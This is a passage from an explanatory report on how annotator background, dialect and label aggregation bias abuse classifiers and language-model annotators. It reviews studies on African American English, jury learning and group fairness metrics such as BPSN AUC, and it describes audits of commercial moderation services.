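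The second study was more like ordinary labelling work. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts, 270 of them in AAE. Two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, and the difference was largest for posts containing the reclaimed slur. Racist beliefs were not significantly linked to either rating of AAE posts, although the link with offensiveness came close to significance. Politics was about as closely linked to ratings of AAE posts as racist beliefs were to ratings of anti-Black posts, so the first study's wide gap between the two kinds of post did not reappear.

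Sap and colleagues had also expected White annotators to rate AAE posts as more toxic than Black annotators did. In the first study, the difference in offensiveness ratings was only 0.14 standard deviations and not significant, and in the second, annotators' race made no difference. The first study had only about 83 Black participants and five AAE posts, so it could have missed a small effect. Even so, the result counts against the idea that simply hiring more Black annotators would solve the AAE problem. Not all Black Americans speak AAE, and those who do don't all feel the same way about it. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting people who speak the dialect, or who at least know that its typical words aren't toxic in themselves.

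*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), a study of workers labelling sexist tweets, objects that attitude research, which correlates questionnaire answers with ratings, reveals little about how workers interpret a post or whether they manage to put their own beliefs aside to follow instructions. This matters because most commercial labelling asks workers to put their beliefs aside.

Annotators also differ in expertise. According to Al Kuwatly and colleagues, Zeerak Waseem found in 2016 that classifiers trained on experts' labels outperformed those trained on amateurs' labels. But which classifier performs better can depend on whose labels count as correct in the test. Al Kuwatly and colleagues allowed for this in their own experiment by testing every classifier on labels from each group and from a mixture of groups.

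One study used Wikipedia comments labelled by 2,190 workers whose gender, age, education and first language were known. For each characteristic, it took comments that at least six people from each of two groups had labelled, then trained 20 classifiers on each group's labels. Classifiers trained on men's and women's labels performed about equally well, but the other three characteristics made a difference. On the mixed test labels, classifiers trained on native English speakers' labels had an average F1 of 81.6%, against 76.4% for non-native speakers'. Training on labels from people over 30 gave scores 2 points higher than training on younger people's, and labels from people with no more than a high school education gave scores 3.4 points higher than those from more educated people. Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels caught more of the attacks while wrongly flagging about as many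 harmless comments, which suggests that non-native speakers had missed some attacks. The differences are statistically clear but modest, and they concern personal attacks on Wikipedia, where dialect probably plays a small part.

### How much background explains

Other researchers have found that demographics matter little. Al Kuwatly and colleagues cite Salminen and colleagues, who compared crowd workers from 50 countries and concluded that interpretations of online hate vary by country, but more by individual. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) cites Hu and Collier, who found that personal characteristics accounted for less than 10% of the variance in annotations.

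Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) give a similar figure in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*. They analysed English and Spanish tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by six people, and concluded that demographics explain about 8% of the variance and the tweets nearly all the rest. Their own estimates suggest a different division. They put the variance at 33.7 between tweets, 5.5 between annotators and 0.3 between languages, and the usual calculation for this kind of model adds a fixed 3.3 for noise. By that calculation, tweets account for 79% of the total, differences between individual annotators for 13%, and noise for the remaining 8%. The 92% that the paper attributes to tweets matches the combined share of tweets, annotators and languages. The study is good evidence that individuals differ even after allowing for their demographics,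 but it does not really measure how much demographics explain.

Even if annotator demographics explained only a small share of the variance in labels, annotation bias could still be harmful. Annotators judge most posts similarly, so differences between the posts will always account for most of the variation. A difference in how annotators judge only AAE posts would barely change the total, but nearly all the resulting errors would harm people who write in AAE. Individual quirks tend to cancel out when several people label a post, but a majority vote will not correct a misunderstanding that most annotators share. Small average demographic effects are therefore compatible with the AAE findings.

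### Language models as annotators

Brown and colleagues tested whether language models label posts more like some demographic groups than others. They compared the labels of three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash) with those of individual people in four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models' labels were about equally likely to match those of annotators from every demographic group, with probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55. They matched White annotators' labels slightly more often on offensiveness and non-White annotators' labels slightly more often on one of the toxicity datasets. The best predictor of a match was how much people agreed with one another about the post, and the choice of model and prompt also mattered more than demographics.

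This is reassuring about averages, but an average over all posts can hide an error that affects one dialect. Dorn and colleagues looked for such an error in emotion labelling, using 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them with many features of AAE. For that half, they treated the judgement of three African American annotators who speak AAE as correct. GPT-4o mini wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in these tweets as in the rest. SpanEmo, an older emotion classifier, did so in 60% of cases, compared with 25% in the rest. On anger, joy and disgust, the models agreed more with nine annotators who did not speak AAE than with the three who did. The labels from the models and from those nine annotators were also more closely tied to profanity than the AAE speakers' labels were. Three people can't represent all speakers of a dialect, and detecting anger is different from detecting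 abuse, but a moderation system that mistakes joking for anger is likely to make similar mistakes about toxicity.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested how 19 models from nine organisations label toxicity. He wrote 20 short, confrontational messages in standard English and converted each into African American English (AAE) without changing the content. Eighteen of the models labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the error appeared in models from the United States, Europe and China, so switching supplier would not have reliably avoided it.

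The test used only twenty invented messages, and invented AAE differs from real AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that AAE converted from standard English by researchers tends to understate the dialect's effect, so the gap on real posts could be larger. Older tools show the same bias. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, gave AAE text an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of standard English.

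The way developers train language models may be part of the cause. They use reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences less well on AAE texts, with accuracy about 4% lower, and often favoured the version in mainstream English. A developer who replaces crowdworkers with a language model may therefore still be relying indirectly on crowdworkers' judgements. Törnberg adds that the usual check, comparing a small sample of the model's labels with human ones, is unlikely to reveal the problem. If the human labels have the same skew, reproducing it will make the model seem more reliable.

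One possible solution is to tell the model whose view to take. Mohammadi and colleagues gave models a persona with a stated gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, but this rarely helped. GPT-4o's accuracy at detecting sexism went from 76% to 75% in English and from 75% to 77% in Spanish, while the larger Llama model's accuracy fell from 64% to 58% in Spanish.

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) had more success asking models to estimate what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. They compared the estimates with the views of at least 50 members of that group. The models' estimates were closer than those of individual people, including people who belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many would object.

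A single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's verdicts on a comment, because one person's "yes" or "no" is a poor guide to the view of a whole group. If 40% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's answer, counted as 1 or 0, has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the average of four women's answers has an expected squared error of 0.06. A model that guesses 60% is wrong by 20 points, but its squared error is 0.04. With enough women, the average becomes more accurate than the model, because its error keeps shrinking as more people answer and the model's bias does not.

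This test covered men, women and non-binary people, but not how AAE speakers would read a post. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse on narrower or less well-documented groups. They consider people indispensable for those groups, and also wherever those affected have a claim to take part in the decision. Both may be true of AAE speakers. Until someone shows that models can predict how AAE speakers read a post, a developer has good reason to ask the speakers themselves.

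## Handling disagreement between annotators

When annotators disagree about a post, most projects take a majority vote and discard the individual labels. Whether that makes sense depends on the project's aim, which may be to have annotators apply one rule consistently or to record how different people judge the same posts. The project has to choose between these aims before labelling starts.

### One rule or many judgements

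*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which annotators all apply one rule, from descriptive annotation, in which they record their own judgements. A platform that wants a filter to enforce its policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying which posts immigrants and other people judge differently needs descriptive ones. Many datasets suit neither purpose because their annotators received a loose definition and relied on their own views where it was unclear.

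To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The table gives the average agreement within each group and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect).

| What annotators received | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
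| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Agreement of 73.9% is only slightly above chance, since a kappa of 0.20 implies that people answering at random, with the same overall mix of labels, would have agreed about 67% of the time. The short definition did not help, so giving annotators one does not make a project prescriptive. By contrast, the guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 were 300 pages long.

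High agreement shows that annotators applied the same rule, but the rule itself may be bad. All 20 annotators could follow a rule that prohibits the woman's post about the bus, and kappa would still be very high. If the rule were written down, she could read it and object to it.

Prescriptive and descriptive annotation projects call for different responses to disagreement. In a prescriptive project, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the team can fix either. In a descriptive project, disagreement is part of what the team set out to collect, so a majority vote discards useful data. But descriptive labels have to represent some population, which takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post, far more than most datasets have.

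### Datasets that define abuse differently

Research teams have tended to write their own rules, which makes their datasets hard to combine. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compared six datasets, five of which appear below.

| Dataset | Label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem (Twitter) | Hate speech | Any of 11 criteria, including slurs, negative stereotypes and unfounded criticism of a minority |
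| Davidson (Twitter) | Hate speech | Expressing hatred of a group or intending to insult its members; other offensive language has its own label |
| HatEval (Twitter) | Hate speech | Disparaging people for a characteristic such as race or gender, with data only on women and immigrants |
| Kumar (Facebook) | Covert aggression | Any aggression that is not overt |
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | Toxic | No definition that Fortuna and colleagues could find |

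A post calling a stranger an idiot would probably be labelled "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and "toxic" in the Kaggle one. In the Waseem and HatEval datasets, it would count as harmless because it does not attack a group. A developer who merged the four datasets would train a classifier on contradictory labels. Other boundaries are just as uncertain. For example, one definition collected in *Define Your Terms* (2024) excludes blasphemy, historical denial and insults to public servants from hate speech.

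Fortuna and colleagues also found contradictions within the Kaggle dataset. Insults and threats are kinds of toxicity in its labelling scheme, yet 301 comments labelled as insults and 22 labelled as threats lacked the label "toxic".

Fortuna and colleagues then turned the words of each post into numbers, averaged them for each label, and measured how close the averages were. "Toxic" in the Kaggle data and "aggression" in the Kumar data were far apart, although both are meant as umbrella terms. That distance may partly reflect Wikipedia and Facebook users discussing different things, so the written definitions are better evidence that the labels are incompatible. Fortuna and colleagues recommend defining labels precisely, reusing existing categories, and arranging labels in a hierarchy. A dataset that separately records whether a post is an insult and whether it attacks a group can be adapted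 to a different rule later.

### What a majority vote does to a minority view

Suppose someone replies "Maybe he had a point" to the woman's post about the bus. Each member of the group that the reply targets would call it abusive with probability 0.8, and anyone else with probability 0.3. A panel of five people includes one member of that group, and all five decide independently. The reply counts as abusive if at least three of them call it abusive.

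- The member says yes with probability 0.8. At least two of the four others must then agree, which has a probability of 0.348.
- The member says no with probability 0.2. At least three of the others must then say yes, which has a probability of 0.084.
- The total is 0.8 × 0.348 + 0.2 × 0.084 = 0.295, or about 30%.

The result depends heavily on who sits on the panel:

| Members of the targeted group, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
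|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an abusive majority | 16% | 30% | 49% | 72% | 87% | 94% |

Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes majority voting worse for the group. A randomly chosen annotator has a 40% chance of calling the reply abusive. With 25 annotators, five of them from the group, the chance that a majority calls it abusive falls to 13%. A larger vote more reliably reflects the prevailing view, which here is that the reply is not abusive.

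A different drawback of small panels is that the verdict depends more on who is chosen. Two one-member panels would reach opposite verdicts on the same reply about 42% of the time. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that similar posts can therefore end up with different labels, even though each annotator was consistent. The classifier then has to learn from labels that look like noise.

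In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used survey data to simulate how the makeup of a moderation team affects the toxicity that different groups perceive. The survey had asked 16,221 Americans to rate the toxicity of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and say which should be removed. In each run, Chen and Lee drew 20 respondents as moderators, used one moderator's recorded answer to decide each comment, and calculated how much this reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men among the moderators rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

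Even when the moderators matched the US population, Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users had the least protection. LGB users were as well protected as everyone else only when about 40% of the moderators were LGB. When a majority of five moderators decided, the figure rose to roughly 70%, as the arithmetic above would suggest. Chen and Lee had to estimate most of the votes for the five-moderator version, because each comment had only about five real ratings. The respondents were also giving their own opinions, so the results apply more directly to volunteer moderation and descriptive labels than to trained staff following detailed guidelines.

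### Keeping every label

The simplest alternative is to train on proportions, known as soft labels. If two of five annotators call the reply abusive, a majority vote records 0 and a soft label records 0.4. The classifier learns to output something close to 0.4. The platform can tell from this score that opinion is divided, but not whether the two annotators were a random pair or the only two immigrants on the panel.

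To preserve that information, a developer can train a model to predict each annotator's label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in several Arabic dialects, calls such models perspectivist. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built three versions using 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post.

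The most successful version, the multi-task model, has a shared part that converts each post into 768 numbers. Eighteen small output layers, one for each annotator, turn those numbers into predictions. Each layer learns only from the posts its annotator labelled, while the shared part learns from every post. For a new post, the model predicts 18 labels and takes the majority. The multi-label model shares more of its network between annotators, and the ensemble consists of 18 separately trained models. The table compares the models' predictions with the annotators' majority label.

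| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3% | 20.5 min |
| Ensemble | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5% | 158.4 min |
| Multi-label | 66.0% | 50.2% | 56.9% | 22.8 min |
| Multi-task | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 22.3 min |

The multi-task model improved F1 only slightly. It wrongly flagged fewer harmless posts, many of which contained slurs or the names of social groups, but it missed more hate speech, which lowered its recall. On a second dataset, about emotions in Reddit comments, it beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. That rose to four when the team dropped annotators who had labelled few comments, though the models' score ranges still largely overlapped.

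Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues estimated their model's uncertainty by multiplying the share of annotators it predicted would label a text "hateful" by the share it predicted would not. The score is 0 when the predicted labels are unanimous and 0.25 when they are evenly split. It averaged 0.049 when the model was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. A platform could send the divided cases to a person, although the model also made some errors when its predictions were nearly unanimous.

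None of this protects a minority by itself. The model still takes a majority vote after predicting each annotator's label, so if few of the 18 annotators belong to the targeted group, their predicted votes will lose too. The developer can, however, combine the predictions in another way.

To avoid training a model for every annotator, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree and trains one model per group. This approach outperformed both majority labels and individual models. But grouping may hide annotators with unusual opinions, whom these methods are supposed to represent. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and found that the algorithms predicted the ratings of people with unusual opinions less accurately. When an annotator's rate of disagreement was one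 standard deviation higher, the prediction error was larger by about 0.025 of the squared rating range. On a scale from 0 to 4, that is an extra 0.4 in squared error. The number of posts a person had labelled made no significant difference, so collecting more labels from dissenters may not be enough to improve these predictions.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning lets the operator decide whose predicted votes count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used the same survey as Chen and Lee, in which each person rated about 20 comments for toxicity from 0 to 4. The method has four steps:

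1. The developer trains a model to predict every annotator's rating of a new comment from its text, the annotator's past ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to. Film services use similar models to predict what a viewer will like.
2. The operator fills 12 seats by characteristic, for example six women and six men, with three seats each for Black, White, Hispanic and Asian jurors.
3. The software draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them.
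4. It repeats the draw 100 times with different people and uses the median result, so that no single group of 12 decides.

The operator can change the jury's makeup to suit the subject, such as by adding women when a comment is about women. The software can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict. For the example reply, a 12-seat jury would need at least five members of the targeted group before its average probability of calling the reply abusive passed 50%.

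The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The improvement was greatest where the standard classifier was least accurate. For Black annotators, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. In the 16 usable responses, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times as high as in the original data. These juries changed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that annotators disagreed about more. Gordon and colleagues did not independently test whether the new decisions were better. Some of the changes may also come from using a different model rather than from the choice of jurors, because they did not compare these juries with an ordinary jury on the same model.

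### Giving more weight to the targeted group

A platform could also keep the panel of one member and four others but count the member's vote three times. The chance that the panel judges the reply abusive then rises from 30% to 61%. However, this chance is 76% if the member votes yes and under 1% if the member votes no, so one person decides almost alone, and one member in five would vote no.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) use one model to identify the group that a post targets and another to predict how several members of that group would rate it. The second model uses annotators' demographics and their survey answers about their experiences online. With this survey data, the average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59 points. They propose using the system to flag posts on which the targeted group probably disagrees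 with the majority, so that people can check the label. Limiting the system to flagging posts is sensible, because in a check of 100 posts the first model named exactly the right groups only 58% of the time.

They argue for listening to the targeted group because its members bear the harm and are likely to know more about it. Neither reason applies to every minority opinion. People with racist beliefs may also be outvoted on a panel, and a jury that gave them more seats would produce a more racist classifier. The argument is harder to apply when a post accuses one group of harming another, because both groups can claim to be the target.

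### Objections

The multi-task model took only two minutes longer to train than the ordinary one, so the extra computing is not a strong objection. Finding suitable annotators is harder. Even with 17,280 survey respondents, Gordon and colleagues had to drop some of the seats that moderators requested because too few annotators had the right combination of characteristics. A prescriptive project doesn't need a representative sample, but it has to pay for detailed guidelines and training.

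A more serious worry is that these methods treat people as representatives of a group, although members of the same group often disagree. When Gordon and colleagues removed individual identities from their model and kept only group membership, its average error was 0.81, so this information accounted for less than a third of the improvement over the standard classifier. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) found that adding demographic information to a model of individual annotators did not significantly improve its predictions of toxicity labels.

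*Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that giving language models annotators' attributes improved predictions only for people with a unique combination of attributes, which suggests that the models had learned to recognise individuals rather than demographic patterns. This could also explain part of the gain that Fleisig and colleagues found, because over 90% of the combinations of answers in their data belonged to a single person. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using predictions to decide which people to ask, not to replace asking them.

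Keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. Someone who clicked the wrong button looks the same in the data as someone with an unpopular opinion, so careless answers could partly explain why Lowmanstone and colleagues found poor predictions for dissenters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an estimate that pure error explains fewer than 25% of disagreements in two datasets of human preferences between AI answers. The share could be quite different for abuse labels.

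In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical model that separates the difficulty of a post, an annotator's general bias, momentary lapses, and how a particular annotator responds to a particular post. Asking people to label some posts twice helps to identify lapses, which should not recur, but it will not reveal that an annotator misreads African American English every time.

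A platform must either remove a post or leave it up, however many perspectives it has modelled. Jury learning also produces a single verdict, but it has the advantage of making the operator state whose views count. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the composition of their juries, and warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid taking a position or accepting blame. Publishing the jury would still give users a poor explanation, because a user who learns that seven of 12 simulated jurors objected does not know which rule the post broke.

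Prescriptive labels based on a published rule seem better for enforcement, with descriptive labels used to write and test the rule. If most members of the targeted group find the reply abusive but the rule allows it, the platform can change the rule or explain publicly why it won't.

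## Measuring whether errors fall unequally on groups

Even if a classifier labels 95% of posts correctly, most of its mistakes may harm one group. To check for this, a tester first decides what makes a post belong to a group, then compares error rates between groups.

### Posts about a group and posts by its members

A post can be linked to a group because it mentions the group or because a member wrote it. "I am a gay man" is linked in both ways. The woman's post about the bus names no group, so a test based on identity terms (words such as "gay" or "Muslim" that name a social group) would leave it out, even if the classifier regularly deleted immigrants' accounts of abuse.

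Errors on posts that mention a group are easier to study than errors on posts by its members, because the mention is in the text. Testers can search for identity terms, ask people to mark which groups a comment refers to, or write test sentences. Dixon, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), studied mentions and pointed out that developers often have no demographic data about authors. To study posts by a group's members, testers must find authors who state their group or infer it from signs such as dialect. These inferences are sometimes wrong, and people may not want a stranger to guess their race or sexuality.

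### Gaps in error rates

The simplest measures compare how often each kind of mistake happens in two groups:

false positive rate gap = false positive rate for one group − false positive rate for the other

false negative rate gap = false negative rate for one group − false negative rate for the other

The false negative rate is 1 − recall. A system with no gap in either rate satisfies a fairness criterion called equality of odds.

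A gap between two groups' error rates may be due to chance if the sample is small. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts in African American English (AAE) and 5% of other harmless posts, and the tester has 2,000 harmless posts per group. The standard error of the difference is √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 2,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 2,000), or 0.83 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 5-point gap, from about 3.4 to 6.6 points. With only 100 posts per group, it runs from about −2.3 to 12.3 points, so the tester can't be confident which group is worse off. If a few people wrote many of the posts, the true uncertainty is larger than these intervals show.

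False negative gaps are harder still to estimate, because random samples contain so little abuse.

Comparing many groups can also exaggerate the differences between them. If a system wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts from every group in the long run, a test on 100 harmless posts from each of eight groups will still produce varying rates, and the gap between the highest and the lowest will average about six percentage points. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, show that simple best-to-worst gaps are inflated in this way and that the usual method of calculating an interval for them is unreliable.

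Even in a large sample, a difference in how often a system flags comments about two groups is not enough to show that it makes more mistakes about one of them. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of 1.8 million online comments. Raters judged 8% of all the comments toxic, and 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people. With the same error rates on both sets (75% recall and a 5% false positive rate), a classifier would flag about 25% of the comments that mention gay or lesbian people but only about 11% of comments overall.

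Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw measured actual errors after noticing that early toxicity classifiers gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. In the training data of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. In a separate sample of the same comments, 9.6% were toxic. If the share was similar in the training data, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

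To test the classifier, the team inserted about 50 identity terms into template sentences, such as "I hate all ..." and "... people are just like everyone else". This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. The team then added up the differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σ |overall false positive rate − false positive rate for the term|

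The original classifier's total was 74.13. Each difference is at most 1, so about 50 terms could not produce that total in a single test. The total presumably covers all ten copies of the classifier that the team trained. If so, the terms' rates differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average. Yet on ordinary Wikipedia comments, the classifier scored a toxic comment above a harmless one 96% of the time, so its overall performance did not reveal the problem.

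The sum counts a term with too many false positives the same as one with unusually few. It can also hide a severe error on one term among small errors on the other 49.

### Comparing scores instead of decisions

Error rates depend on the threshold, and a gap at 0.70 may vanish at 0.90. Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed measures that compare the scores themselves. Three of them use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abusive post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores. The team calls posts outside the group the background and calculates, for each group:

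- **Subgroup AUC:** the probability that an abusive post in the group scores higher than a harmless post in the group.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative): the probability that an abusive background post scores higher than a harmless post in the group. A low value points to false positives for the group.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive): the probability that an abusive post in the group scores higher than a harmless background post. A low value points to false negatives for the group.

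A small invented example shows why one of them is not enough.

| | Scores of harmless posts | Scores of abusive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the group | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Background posts | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.70 |

Within the group, both abusive posts outscore both harmless ones, so subgroup AUC is 1. BNSP AUC is also 1. But the harmless group post at 0.60 outscores the abusive background post at 0.55, so only three of the four pairs are in the right order and BPSN AUC is 0.75. Any threshold low enough to catch both abusive background posts will also flag that harmless post.

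Borkan and colleagues added two average equality gaps (AEGs), which detect shifts too small to put harmless posts above abusive ones. For harmless posts:

negative AEG = ½ − probability that a harmless background post scores higher than a harmless post in the group

A value of zero means no overall shift. In the example, the value is 0.5, the maximum, because both harmless posts in the group score higher than both harmless background posts. The positive AEG is the same comparison for abusive posts.

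Even all five measures together can miss a difference. In one of the team's simulations, the group's scores had the same averages as the background's but were more spread out, and none of the measures detected this. A platform whose threshold fell where only the group's scores reached would make mistakes only about the group. Because the measures ignore the threshold, they also can't show how many people a platform's actual threshold affects.

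Borkan and colleagues used the template sentences to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had built to reduce the bias. In the first model, BPSN AUC was 0.57 for "gay" and 0.43 for "homosexual", so harmless sentences with "homosexual" usually outscored toxic sentences about other groups. In the sixth, the figures rose to 0.84 and 0.91. But the negative AEG for "gay" only fell from 0.48 to 0.47. Harmless sentences with the word still outscored about 97% of other harmless sentences, although they usually scored below the toxic ones.

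Both models showed more bias on real comments than on the templates, especially for comments about Black, gay and Jewish people. Raters had marked the groups mentioned in 450,000 comments, so the labels covered phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of identity terms would miss. A classifier that does well on simple templates may therefore still be unfair in use.

### Swapping one word

Counterfactual token fairness is a measure of how a score changes when a post names a different group. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, introduced it with the example that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" toxic but "Some people are straight" nontoxic. One version of the measure, averaged over many pairs of sentences, is:

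counterfactual token fairness score = score with the dominant group's term − score with the marginalised group's term

If the "straight" sentence scored 0.20 and the "gay" sentence 0.65, the result would be −0.45. The tester doesn't need to label the sentences as abusive or not, because they differ by only one word and the difference in scores must come from it.

That difference is unfair only if the swap doesn't change the sentence's meaning. Replacing "Black" with "white" in a sentence about slavery does change it. The method also can't test posts that name no group, such as the woman's. And a classifier that wrongly flags both sentences can still score zero.

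*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to five commercial moderation services, using 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the scores in every service and on both sets of sentences, and the measure averaged −0.24 for terms about gay people. Terms for Latino people mostly lowered the scores.

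Google's service wrongly flagged very many harmless posts about Muslims, but swapping in Muslim identity terms did not raise its scores much. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words such as "Islam" caused the false positives. A swap test without those words would have missed the problem.

### Testing posts by Black and LGBTQ authors

Davidson and colleagues grouped tweets by who wrote them rather than by whom they mentioned. They trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues examined, and ran all five classifiers on a separate set of tweets. A dialect model like the one Sap and colleagues used had estimated how closely each of these tweets resembled the language of Black or white neighbourhoods. The team kept users whose tweets averaged at least 80% typical of one or the other. This gave 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5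 million "white-aligned" tweets, from which the team drew repeated random samples.

| Training dataset | Label applied by the classifier | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem (labelled by activists) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
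| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

"Racism" in the first dataset was the only negative label that a classifier applied more often to white-aligned tweets, at 0.3% against 0.1%. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the dataset in the second row, so its results also suggest that using expert annotators does not solve the problem.

These figures are flag rates, not false positive rates, because nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in what people wrote. Davidson and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with the slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, the classifier trained on the Davidson data called 42% of black-aligned tweets offensive, against 35% of white-aligned ones. It applied the more serious label, "hate", more often to white-aligned tweets,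 as one would hope. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, however, the classifier trained on the Founta data applied "hate" to 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones.

Vocabulary therefore explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. The agreement between five datasets is good evidence that the problem is widespread. To measure its size, someone who understands the dialect would have to label the test tweets for abuse.

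In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) chose publicly known authors so that they did not have to guess anyone's identity. They ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective and compared the scores with those of white nationalists. According to Sabadin and colleagues, a significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic. Dias Oliva and colleagues attribute this to "mock impoliteness", playful insults that LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility. A classifier that scores these insults by their literal meaning will rate them as attacks.

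Comparing accounts in this way does not give an error rate either. Jigsaw designed the score to measure rudeness, not hate, and a white nationalist can call for deportations politely, so some of the low scores may have been correct. The study provides stronger evidence that toxicity scores are a poor way to find hate than it does about how often Perspective misread drag queens.

### Audits of commercial services

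Hartmann and colleagues ran five million queries for their audit between March and August 2024. The table gives error rates on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that they balanced so that half were toxic. The last two columns show the groups for which each service had the lowest and highest pinned AUC. This earlier measure by Dixon and colleagues is the AUC on a test set that combines posts about one group with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset.

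| Service | False positive rate | False negative rate | Lowest pinned AUC | Highest pinned AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 85% (LGBTQ) | 96% (disabled) |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 45% (disabled) | 73% (Latino) |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 58% (Black) | 73% (female) |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 72% (LGBTQ) | 87% (Latino) |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 86% (LGBTQ) | 98% (Latino) |

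Perspective may have had an advantage on Civil Comments, because Jigsaw built that dataset using Perspective's labelling guidelines. Google's service missed few toxic comments because it flagged most comments, including most harmless ones. On another dataset, it flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. A tester who measured only false negatives would have rated it excellent. Reporting only false positives can mislead in the opposite direction. Sabadin and colleagues found that, by this measure, a language that a system processed poorly appeared to be the most fairly treated.

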